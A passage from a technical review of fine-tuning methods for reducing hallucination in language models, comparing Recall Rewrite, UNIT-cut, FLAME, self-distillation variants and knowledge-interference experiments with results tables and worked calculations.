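By contrast, the small model Gemma 3 4B, which is about the size of the Qwen model, had stored only 42.9% of the facts and knew 10.5% without reasoning first. So about 64% of the facts it didn't know were missing, and it had stored the other 36% but couldn't recall them without reasoning. If Qwen is similar, most of the claims that Recall Rewrite removes are missing from the model, but a substantial minority may be stored. The share could differ a lot, because the facts in OASST1 are more varied and the two quizzes have different pass marks.

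Calderon and colleagues also found that rewording a question made no significant difference to a model's success rate, while reversing it often did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Five rewordings in the same direction may therefore add less to Recall Rewrite than they seem to, and a reversed question might test more. But these are overall success rates, and a model could still recall a particular fact under one wording and miss it under another.

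Asking a model the same question more times wouldn't necessarily reveal the facts it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier that used a model's internal states to judge answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. A quiz that sampled ten answers per question would classify those facts as unknown.

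Recall is the right test for predicting what a chatbot can say reliably, because a stored fact is of little use to a user if the model can't produce it. Recall is less clearly the right test for choosing training data. Training on a stored fact might teach the model to retrieve it, whereas training on a missing one can only teach the model to memorise or guess. The PaLM 2 experiments on short questions give some support to this distinction, since facts the model recalled only some of the time made better training examples than facts it always recalled.

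UNIT-cut may have an advantage here because it scores each claim with the preceding text in view, which is closer to Calderon's test for stored facts than a quiz is. Hints in that text can inflate the score, but they may also help keep some facts that the model has stored but can't yet recall. Neither Becker nor Calderon tested whether those facts cause hallucination when they stay in the demonstrations. A developer could test this by restoring two sets of deleted claims, one stored in the model and one missing from it, and training a separate copy of the model on each.

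## Rewording and self-distillation that keep the reference facts

Recall Rewrite deletes the facts that a model fails to recall. Self-distillation methods, in which a model supplies part of its own training signal, keep those facts in the training data. They change how the model learns the facts, either by rewording the answer or by limiting how much training changes the model's predictions. Researchers developed most of these methods to stop models from losing old skills while learning new ones, so the evidence on hallucination is mostly indirect.

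### Rewording an answer in the model's own style

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). They start with a chat model that a developer wants to specialise, for instance in arithmetic. Training it on arithmetic answers often makes it worse at other things. Yang and colleagues think this is because the new answers don't look like anything the model would write, so they have the model reword them first:

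1. Show the model an instruction P with its reference answer R, and tell it: "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
2. Sample a new answer, R̃ ~ p_M(· | P, R).
3. Check the new answer. For an arithmetic problem, compare its final number with the reference's. If they match, the training answer R′ is R̃, and otherwise it is R.
4. Fine-tune the model to give R′ in reply to the instruction alone, by minimising L(θ) = −log p_θ(R′ | P).

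The template for arithmetic also tells the model it is an expert in maths and starts its answer with a prompt to think step by step. The only check the paper describes is comparing final numbers. A biography has no final number, so it would presumably go into training no matter how the model had reworded it.

### Unknown facts survive the rewording

The prompt includes the reference answer when the model rewrites it, but not when the model trains on the rewritten answer. The main difference from FLAME is that FLAME's model writes without a reference, so it can only include what it recalls or guesses.

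Suppose the human answer opens "Hollenbeck hailed from Graz (b. 1893)". The model easily rewords this as "Hollenbeck was born in Graz in 1893" because it can copy the town and the year. The next table gives invented probabilities for three words, given only the instruction and the preceding text, and the training loss (−log of the probability) for each.

| | Human answer | Reworded answer |
|---|---|---|
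| First verb | "hailed": 0.01, loss 4.6 | "was": 0.70, loss 0.4 |
| Birthplace | "Graz": 0.09, loss 2.4 | "Graz": 0.09, loss 2.4 |
| Birth year | "1893": 0.01, loss 4.6 | "1893": 0.01, loss 4.6 |

Rewording an answer to sound like the model removes nearly all the loss from the unfamiliar verb. All the loss from the unfamiliar facts remains, because the answer's claims are still outside K(M).

A reference answer's claims easily carry over into the reworded version, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. The task is to classify eight places as countries, states or cities, and the reference answer wrongly lists Tennessee as a city. The reworded answer repeats the mistake, although Llama 2 would almost certainly call Tennessee a state if asked directly.

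Rewording can also add claims. In another example, the reference names three types of machine learning in one sentence, and the model expands that sentence into three paragraphs of definitions and applications. Those additions come from the model, so they have the same weakness as FLAME's unchecked answers. In a third example, about selecting part of a list in Python, the reworded answer contains two errors that don't appear in the printed part of the reference. It describes `a[-2]` as returning the last two elements of a list, but that expression returns only the second-last. It also describes `a[1:3:2]` as returning the elements at positions 1, 3 and 5, but that expression returns only the one at position 1. The reference explains that such a selection stops before its end position, so the second error contradicts text in the prompt.

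### What rewording preserves

Most of the experiments use Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each pair in the table gives accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, then after SDFT.

| Training data | Tool use | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool use | 34.8 / 36.6 | 21.5 / 29.1 | 9.8 / 15.2 |
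| Arithmetic | 17.9 / 17.9 | 31.9 / 34.4 | 12.2 / 14.6 |
| Coding | 3.6 / 8.0 | 23.2 / 24.9 | 18.9 / 18.3 |

SDFT does about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the skill being trained, and it usually loses less of the other two skills. It doesn't prevent the loss completely, since after training on code, tool-use accuracy is 8.0%, less than half its starting value.

The effects on safety and helpfulness are larger. The original model gave a safe response to 99.8% of harmful requests, and to 88.9% when the researchers added text designed to defeat its safeguards. After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the figures fell to 81.7% and 26.5%. With SDFT they were 96.4% and 72.7%. On the 805 Alpaca Eval instructions, GPT-4 rated the original model's answers above those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time. Ordinary training on arithmetic reduced that to 23.4%, while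 SDFT kept it at 66.7%. The arithmetic references are a few terse lines of calculation, so the model trained directly on them had probably learned to answer everything tersely.

Yang and colleagues tested their models on five multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, including TruthfulQA, but didn't test the factual accuracy of long answers. Neither ordinary fine-tuning nor fine-tuning on reworded answers changed the scores much. Because ordinary fine-tuning did little damage on these benchmarks, they can't show whether rewording would prevent such damage. The blind-guessing account gives no reason to expect a model trained on reworded biographies to invent fewer facts than one trained on the originals.

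### Learning from probabilities

A reworded answer still gives the model one correct next word at each point. Newer methods have it match a whole distribution over possible next words, which conveys how acceptable the alternatives are. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity as in the analysis of FLAME's training objective. For two distributions p and q, it is

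KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The divergence KL(p ‖ q) grows as q gives less probability to tokens that p makes likely. Its value depends on the order of p and q. If p is the distribution to copy (the teacher) and q is the distribution of the model being trained (the student), KL(p ‖ q) is the forward divergence and KL(q ‖ p) is the reverse.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this idea in a method that they also call Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning. To avoid confusion, "on-policy SDFT" here means their version, since "on-policy" is the usual term for training on text that the current model has just written. It uses two copies of one model. The student receives only the instruction. The teacher also receives a demonstration, with a request to answer in its own way. The student writes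 an answer y, both copies assign probabilities at each position in it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

L(θ) = KL(p_θ(· | P) ‖ p_T(· | P, R)).

The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so the teacher also improves during training. The theory in Shenfeld and colleagues' paper requires the reverse divergence, but they report that the forward divergence worked best in practice.

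The method depends on the demonstration making the teacher much better than the student without changing its style too much. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a copy trained by ordinary SFT. A teacher that can read the solution should do well, and it could supply Hollenbeck's birth year from a demonstration just as easily. One of the paper's tests is meant to teach new facts, using questions about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ends.

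Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that student-written answers are a poor place to learn new facts. If the student writes that Hollenbeck was born in Prague in 1901, the teacher has to judge the rest of a sentence that is already wrong. Their method, Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), has both copies read the reference answer itself, one token at a time. The teacher also has the full reference in its prompt, with a request to repeat it. For a reference of T tokens, the loss is

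L(θ) = (1/T) Σ KL(p_T(· | P, R, R₁…R_{t−1}) ‖ p_θ(· | P, R₁…R_{t−1})), summed over t = 1 to T.

If the teacher assigned probability 1 to every reference token, each term would reduce to −log p_θ(R_t), the ordinary SFT loss, so GCD differs from SFT only where the teacher is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues examined such positions in tool-use data and found that the alternatives mostly differed in phrasing, such as "weight" for "mass" or "impacted" for "influenced". At these positions, SFT raised the average probability of the reference token from 0.10 to 0.94, and GCD raised it to 0.86. A year that the teacher can copy from its prompt, such as "1893", has few plausible alternatives, so the two methods should treat it almost identically.

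### Results on new facts

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 400 questions about news from after their models' training data ends. They trained on paraphrased questions and answers and tested on the originals, so the models had to learn the facts, not just one wording. Each cell below gives the percentage of news questions answered correctly, then the score on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions.

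| | Before training | SFT | On-policy SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5 / 58.6 | 36.8 / 36.8 | 10.3 / 53.9 | 38.0 / 36.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.0 / 53.5 | 35.5 / 36.5 | 7.8 / 54.0 | 38.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 / 54.5 | 48.3 / 38.5 | 5.8 / 53.4 | 45.8 / 40.2 |

Models trained with GCD learned the news about as well as those trained with SFT, and their TruthfulQA scores fell about as much, by 14 to 22 points. Models trained with on-policy SDFT kept their TruthfulQA scores but learned little.

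The drop on TruthfulQA is the closest these results come to measuring hallucination, but it is hard to interpret. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by at most 4.4 points in the same GCD and SFT runs, so the models hadn't lost most of what they knew. Training on 400 short, direct answers may have taught them to prefer such answers, and many TruthfulQA questions invite a direct answer that is a popular myth. This would be a change in behaviour more than a loss of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and no one scored longer answers from these models claim by claim.

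The poor result for on-policy SDFT conflicts with the original paper, which reports that the method beat SFT at learning both knowledge and skills. Model size may account for some of this. On their project page, Shenfeld and colleagues report that on-policy SDFT does worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters but beats it by 4 points at 7 billion and 7 points at 14 billion, because larger models make better use of a demonstration in the prompt. But Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama learned the least news of all. The original test also gave the model far more practice, with questions and answers about five times as long as the 200,000 tokens of source articles.

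The direction of the divergence matters too. When Zhu and colleagues switched GCD to the reverse form, accuracy on the news fell from 38.0% to 11.0% for Qwen2.5 3B. A small calculation suggests why. Say the teacher gives "1893" a probability of 0.98, the student gives it 0.01, and all other years count as one alternative. The forward divergence pushes up the student's score for "1893" with a strength equal to the gap between the two probabilities, 0.97. Under the reverse divergence the push is only 0.08, because it scales with the probability that the student already gives the word. The less the student knows about a fact, the more slowly the reverse form teaches it. (On-policy SDFT ran with the forward form in this comparison, so its poor result has some other cause.)

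Reverse KL might therefore help reduce hallucination, since a method that barely teaches the model unknown facts could still teach it style. Nobody has tested it on long answers for this purpose.

### New facts that damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. By this definition, a model hallucinates if it correctly placed Milan in Italy before fine-tuning but gets this wrong afterwards. Inventing a birthplace for someone it had no information about doesn't count.

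Their main experiment trains Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 16,000 short questions about four relations, such as which country a place is in. By Gekhman and colleagues' test, the model securely knows the facts behind half of the questions and doesn't know the facts behind the other half. They measure forgetting on a separate set of well-known facts that never appears in training. Accuracy on this set peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format and ended at 78%, which is the 15-point drop described earlier.

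Their remedy adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(R | P) + λ · KL(p_T ‖ p_θ), with the divergence averaged over the answer's tokens.

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, saved after one epoch of training on known facts only. Unlike the teachers in on-policy SDFT and GCD, it has no reference answer in its prompt and doesn't supply the new fact. The first term trains the model to answer a new question with "Greece", while the second keeps the rest of the distribution close to where it was. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1.

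The two terms pull against each other, and the balance can be worked out exactly for a single answer token if the temperature setting is left aside. The loss is lowest when

p_θ(v) = (1[v is the reference token] + λ p_T(v)) / (1 + λ),

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, a fact to which the teacher gave a probability of 0.01 ends up at 0.505. That makes it the model's most probable answer, so a test that takes the top answer counts it as learned. A chatbot that samples its answers would still give something else about half the time. The temperature of 0.5 that Kaplan and colleagues use would change these numbers somewhat.

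They compared this penalty with methods that restrict the weights directly. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, an ℓ2 penalty pulls them back towards a saved copy, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) mainly protects the weights that matter most for known facts. Each row gives the best setting they found, except the self-distillation row, which gives their default after 50 epochs.

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
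|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| SFT on known facts only | 95.8% | – |

Self-distillation recovers 12.8 of the 17.8 points that separate ordinary SFT from training on known facts alone, and the model still learns almost all the new facts. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where held-out accuracy was about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% without it.

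A different approach is to train only the attention layers, the part of the network that moves information between words. The unknown facts stay in the data, but the model hardly learns any of them. This could suit a developer who wants to use human answers for their style but lacks the resources to test the model on every claim. However, the model may still learn to guess blindly at unfamiliar questions, even if it can't memorise their answers.

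Zhu and colleagues tried a similar penalty, but their model learned much less of the news once λ reached 0.3. They trained for only four epochs and used the original model as the teacher. Kaplan and colleagues found that models learn new facts much more slowly with that teacher, and that a larger λ also delays learning, so the penalty seems to need a well-chosen teacher and a longer training run.

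Knowledge-aligned SFT may reduce coverage, because training only on facts the model knows securely seems to make less secure facts harder to recall. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked facts that the model gives only occasionally and never as its first choice. Accuracy on these started at about 15–17% and fell to 4–5% when the training data contained only securely known facts, compared with about 14% under ordinary SFT. Gekhman and colleagues' results on partly recalled facts are consistent with this.

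### Testing the interference explanation

New facts might displace old ones for at least three reasons. The model may have limited room, it may be learning a habit of answering without regard to what it knows, or the new facts may interfere with similar ones already stored. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

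The model learned both kinds perfectly. After a million plausible names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points, whereas identifiers never cost more than about 4 points, however many the model learned. This is strong evidence against a simple shortage of room. With 10,000 facts, replacing one or two pieces of each plausible name with random characters gave intermediate results:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop on real places |
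|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Plausible name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the cosine between the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x has a key k_x, the direction that represents it inside the network, and each answer y has a direction u_y. The memory is a matrix W that adds up one product u kᵀ for every stored fact, and the score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ W k_x. A training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of y for an old subject h by

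η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures how far two directions agree. The last factor explains why names matter. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also nudges Milan towards Greece, because the two keys are similar, while the key for a random identifier should barely touch Milan's.

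This account may also explain why restricting predictions helps more than restricting weights. A weight penalty is the same for all changes of a given size, including those that don't affect Milan, while a prediction penalty acts directly on the scores that the interference disturbs. In another test, the prediction penalty worked just as well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but didn't help when it covered 76 random ones.

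The theory, which Kaplan and colleagues describe as qualitative, is less convincing as a quantitative account. It predicts that forgetting rises with the sum of squared overlaps between the new keys and an old one. With the measured similarities, that sum is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 202,500, for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 plausible names. The identifiers should therefore cause far more forgetting, but they caused less. Part of the 0.45 may be shared by all of the model's internal representations, in which case the true overlap is much smaller.

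The experiment is also weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing than they suggest. It counts against a habit that spreads equally to every question, but in Kang and colleagues' experiments the guessing depended on how unfamiliar a question was. A model could easily learn to treat strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" as a separate class. A habit learned from Bergadena would be harder to confine to made-up names, because Bergadena looks like a real city.

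### From short questions to instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca instructions and tested it on 229 short questions about facts it had known securely. The original model answered 82% correctly. With ordinary SFT, accuracy rose to 86.9% after three epochs but fell to 79.5% after five. Final accuracy was 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. On 200 Alpaca Eval instructions, the self-distilled model scored 52.3% and the ordinary one 50.5%, which the researchers consider within the normal variation between runs.

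At the end of training, self-distillation and ordinary SFT differ by about 13 questions out of 229. Ordinary SFT had the best result overall at the third epoch, so a developer who stopped there would have lost nothing on this test. Self-distillation is more useful when the developer can't tell when to stop, or needs to train longer to improve something else. The test again uses short questions, so it doesn't show what happens to the claims in a long answer.

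### Keeping the facts without the damage

Prereq-Tune, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with unknown facts by teaching them first. It uses two LoRA adapters, which are removable sets of added weights. The first adapter learns the facts in the demonstrations. The second then learns from the demonstrations with the first attached and frozen, and the developer removes the first before deployment. When Hollenbeck's biography comes up in the second stage, the model can already recall the year 1893, so retrieving it lowers the loss and learning to guess helps less.

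Both explanations predict that Prereq-Tune will help, either because the second adapter trains on facts the model can recall, which reduces guessing, or because most of the damage from interference should be in the first adapter, which the developer discards. Its success therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right. Comparing the model's accuracy on old facts with and without the first adapter would be more informative, because only the interference explanation predicts a clear improvement when that adapter is removed.

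The two explanations differ more sharply when a developer keeps unknown facts in the demonstrations but prevents the model's other predictions from drifting. If interference causes most hallucination, also deleting the unknown claims should help little. Kaplan and colleagues' results come fairly close to this for facts the model already knew, with 90.8% accuracy when the unknown facts stay in and 95.8% when they are left out.

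If blind guessing is the main cause, the same developer should see little improvement on unfamiliar subjects, because the demonstrations would still train the model to write full biographies of people it has no knowledge of. The Biography test can detect this because it includes many obscure people, but Kaplan and colleagues' held-out test can't, because every question in it is about a fact the model knew.

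Both accounts could easily be right, with interference explaining errors about familiar subjects and guessing explaining errors about unfamiliar ones. In that case, whether a drift penalty reduces guessing would depend on how its teacher responds to an unfamiliar name. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher trained only on questions it could answer, so a student that stays close to it has no example of declining to answer. A teacher that had learned to answer "I don't know" about Hollenbeck might pass that on to the student, but the penalty would then work against the demonstration that gives her date of birth.

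## How much factuality the methods recover under one setup

The published scores for these methods come from different models, training data and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Becker and colleagues compared FLAME, UNIT-cut, Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite under one setup, but left out HALT, NOVA and the self-distillation methods.

### Five models from the same starting point

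Each model starts as the pretrained Qwen3 4B and trains on its own version of the same 3,468 OASST1 demonstrations. Every run makes five passes over the data in batches of 32, at a learning rate of 0.00001. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.) The trained model then writes a paragraph about each of 500 entries from WildHallucinations and a biography of each of 500 people. GPT-4 splits the answers into claims, and GPT-4o mini checks the WildHallucinations claims against Google results and the Biography claims against the person's Wikipedia page.

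"Share supported" in the tables pools the claims from every answer that isn't a refusal, so longer answers count for more. FActScore averages the supported share of each answer over all 500 prompts and counts a refusal as 100%. As a check on data size, the last row shows ordinary SFT on Tülu 3, a much larger open mixture of instruction data.

| WildHallucinations | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
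|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 74.4 |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 74.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 78.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 84.1 |
| Ordinary SFT on Tülu 3 | 1 | 6,452 | 79.1% | 77.2 |

| Biography | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
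| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |
| Ordinary SFT on Tülu 3 | 1 | 2,689 | 34.4% | 33.3 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest FActScore on both tests, followed by UNIT-cut and Evidence Rewrite. FLAME does no better than ordinary SFT. Recall Rewrite's lead over ordinary SFT, FLAME and UNIT-cut is statistically significant on both tests. But the significance calculations only account for variation between prompts, and each row seems to come from a single training run, so a gap of a point or two may be noise.

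These gains are measured against ordinary SFT, so they don't show how much lost accuracy the methods recovered. On Llama 2 70B, FLAME recovered about 57% of the points lost through ordinary SFT. Becker and colleagues don't report a score for the pretrained Qwen model, so the same percentage can't be calculated here, and ordinary SFT may have lowered the model's accuracy by a lot or very little.

The Tülu 3 row suggests that more data doesn't solve the problem. The model trained on it scores 2.8 points higher than the OASST1 model on WildHallucinations but 0.8 points lower on Biography. The row also suggests that short answers aren't necessarily accurate, since the Tülu 3 model's biographies average about 16 checkable claims, compared with 28 for the OASST1 model, and a slightly smaller share of them is supported. Tülu 3 differs from OASST1 in content as well as size, though, so this is only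 a rough check on either point.

### Why FLAME shows no gain here

Lin and colleagues found that FLAME gained 4.8 points on biographies. In this replication, FLAME and ordinary SFT both scored 74.4 on WildHallucinations, and FLAME scored 33.4 on Biography, compared with 34.1 for SFT. FLAME's pooled share of supported claims was 3.6 points lower than SFT's on WildHallucinations and 2.0 points lower on Biography.

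The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Llama 2 70B | Qwen3 4B |
| Answers sampled per fact-seeking instruction | 10 | apparently 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Model that sorts the instructions | their own fine-tuned Llama 2 70B | GPT-4o mini |
| Search model that picks the examples | DRAGON+ | BGE-large |
| Extra training data | 1,630 grading examples | none |
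| People in the biography test | 183 | 500 |

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Model size is an obvious candidate. A small model has learned fewer facts, so more of what it writes about an obscure person is guesswork, and FLAME trains on those guesses. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that fine-tuning 7B models on self-written text beat fine-tuning them on reference text in six of nine comparisons.

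The number of samples and the learning rate may matter together. Lin and colleagues trained for 500 updates of 32 examples each, so the model trained on each of its sampled answers roughly once. Suppose it had written ten biographies of Marta Hollenbeck, the invented chemist, with birthplaces split among Vienna, Graz and Prague. Training on all ten would teach it little about where she was born, because the birthplaces conflict. If the replication used one sample, the model trained on the same biography five times, at ten times the learning rate. It could then start to memorise Prague as her birthplace, which is no better than memorising an unfamiliar fact from a human answer, and Prague is also false. Rerunning the replication with ten samples and the lower learning rate would test this and take little compute.

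Evidence Rewrite, which also starts from answers the model wrote itself but checks them, scores 3.9 points higher than FLAME on WildHallucinations and 6.5 points higher on Biography. This gives some support to the idea that guesses are the problem. Part of the gain could come from other changes, because Evidence Rewrite also expands the answers first and uses GPT-4o mini to write the final text.

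### Taking the FActScore apart

Recall Rewrite's 76.4 on Biography is 42.3 points above ordinary SFT, but it doesn't mean that three quarters of what the model writes is true. The model refused 252 of the 500 prompts, and each refusal scored 100. The average for the other 248 is therefore

(500 × 76.4 − 252 × 100) / 248 ≈ 52.4.

The same calculation gives 33.6 for ordinary SFT, 42.8 for UNIT-cut and 39.2 for Evidence Rewrite, so Recall Rewrite still leads, but by a much smaller margin. Min and colleagues, who also leave out refusals, warned that the score still measures only precision, so a model that often abstains or writes fewer facts can score higher.

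The 252 people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe were mostly hard cases. For 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the claims in the ordinary SFT model's biography were true. A fairer comparison therefore uses the 248 people whom both models described. For these people, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims per biography (49% supported), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 supported and 8.0 unsupported (56% supported).

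Part of the improvement comes from refusals. Just leaving out the people whom Recall Rewrite refuses to describe raises ordinary SFT's share supported from 36% to 49%. The remaining gain of about 8 points comes from better answers about the same people. On WildHallucinations, where the model refuses far less, refusals account for about 3 points and better answers for about 5.

The size of the refusal effect also depends on how many refusals the training data contains. When Becker and colleagues reduced the number from 302, in the main version of Recall Rewrite, to 100, the model refused only 66 of the 500 biography prompts, and its FActScore fell from 76.4 to 49.7. The share of its claims that were supported fell to 43.9%, slightly below the 45.1% for UNIT-cut, which has no refusal option in its rewriting prompt. On WildHallucinations the score fell only from 84.1 to 82.1. So Recall Rewrite's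 large lead on Biography depends heavily on teaching the model to refuse, and isn't good evidence that a quiz identifies known claims better than a confidence score does.

### Supported and unsupported claims

Whether a method helps users depends on how many false claims it removes and how many true ones are lost with them. The published tables count only supported claims, but the number of unsupported claims can be calculated from the percentage supported. Ordinary SFT produced 5,061 supported claims on Biography, or 36.0% of the total, so it made about 14,060 claims, of which about 9,000 were unsupported.

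The next table applies this arithmetic to each method and shows the change from ordinary SFT. The figures are rounded.

| | WildHallucinations: unsupported | WildHallucinations: supported | Biography: unsupported | Biography: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | +450 | −180 | +840 | +5 |
| UNIT-cut | −580 | +50 | −2,860 | −20 |
| Evidence Rewrite | −510 | −220 | −4,000 | −1,400 |
| Recall Rewrite | −1,310 | −1,900 | −7,000 | −2,500 |

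UNIT-cut looks much better here than in the FActScore ranking. It removes nearly a quarter of the unsupported claims on WildHallucinations and nearly a third on Biography, while losing almost no supported ones. This is surprising because the filter always removes a quarter of the claims it scores, using a signal that only weakly separates true claims from false ones. The noise in the signal may matter less in training than in a fact-checker, because a model learns from thousands of claims at once and not every decision has to be right.

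Recall Rewrite removes far more errors. On Biography it avoids 2.8 unsupported claims for each supported one it loses, which most people would accept. On WildHallucinations it loses more supported claims than unsupported ones. Compared with UNIT-cut on that test, it avoids about 720 more unsupported claims but loses about 1,950 more supported ones, so it is the better choice only for someone who minds a false claim at least 2.7 times as much as they value a true one. That might well describe a doctor looking up a drug, but probably not someone curious about a video game. On Biography, the threshold for preferring it to UNIT-cut is only 0.6.

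The Recall Rewrite model makes about 1,900 fewer supported claims on WildHallucinations than the ordinary SFT model, mostly because its answers are shorter. Becker and colleagues compared the 444 entries that both models described. The SFT model averaged 17.1 supported and 4.5 unsupported claims per entry, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 13.8 and 2.6. Over 444 entries, the difference of 3.3 supported claims per entry accounts for roughly 1,470 of the lost claims, and refusals account for the rest.

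Recall Rewrite loses 1.7 supported claims for each unsupported claim it removes, whereas cutting claims at random from the ordinary SFT answers would lose almost four. But stopping early would probably also beat random cutting, because Min and colleagues found that the later parts of biographies were significantly less accurate in all three commercial systems they studied. A baseline like the one in the HALT paper, with human answers trimmed to the length of Recall Rewrite's, would show how much the choice of claims adds.

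Some answers do suggest that the model learned more than to write shorter answers. The ordinary SFT model wrote that Berlin's Brandenburg Gate was finished in 1793, commemorated the Peace of Westphalia and was made of white marble, all of which is false. The Recall Rewrite model gave the date as 1791 and left out the treaty and the marble, and all 11 of its claims passed the check.

Higher accuracy doesn't always reduce coverage. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3 4B made 6,100 supported claims on Biography, more than any of the models trained on OASST1, and 60.5% of its claims were supported. It refused 243 prompts but wrote much longer biographies for the rest. Alibaba hasn't released its fine-tuning data, and the model went through further training stages, so it's unclear which part of its training produced this result.

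### Changing only the share of known claims

The ranking of the four methods can't show that unknown facts cause hallucination, because the methods also differ in their source answers, rewriting models and number of refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on Recall Rewrite's data, varying the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and settings the same.

The experiment used three training sets, each with the same 1,777 full answers and 302 refusals. Among claims that need stored knowledge, one set kept only known claims, another kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown ones. All three sets kept the claims that need no stored knowledge.

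| Known claims | Test | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | WildHallucinations | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% | 86.1 |
| 50% | WildHallucinations | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% | 80.4 |
| 0% | WildHallucinations | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% | 79.5 |
| 100% | Biography | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | Biography | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | Biography | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

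The model trained only on known claims is clearly the most accurate, which is the best evidence in the paper that training on unknown claims does harm. Answer length doesn't explain the result, because on WildHallucinations the models trained on 100% and 50% known claims both make about 16 checkable claims per answer, yet the share of claims that are supported differs by 6 points. Some of that gap must come from the extra refusals, since the model that refuses more probably avoids harder subjects. But in the main comparison, 55 refusals accounted for only about 3 points on this test, so the extra refusals are unlikely to explain all 6.

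All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but on Biography the one trained only on known claims refused 214 times, while the others refused 13 and 4 times. This fits what Kang and colleagues found with "I don't know" answers. Unfamiliarity is a useful signal of a refusal when the full answers in the training data contain only familiar facts, but a much weaker one when they also contain unfamiliar facts.

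The experiment is less clear about how the harm grows as the share of unknown claims rises. The 50% and 0% models score almost alike on both tests, although the 50% model trained on far more known claims. Making half the claims unknown may already do all the damage. Differences in answer length may also hide some of the harm, since Becker and colleagues didn't control the number of claims per training answer, which was 16.5 in the 100% set, 13.8 in the 50% set and 12.6 in the 0% set.

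The training answers differ in length because unknown claims are rarer than known ones. For example, if an answer has four claims that need no stored knowledge, eight known claims and two unknown ones, the 100% version keeps twelve claims, the 50% version eight and the 0% version six. If shorter training answers make a model more cautious, the difference in length would help the 0% model and could bring it level with the 50% model.

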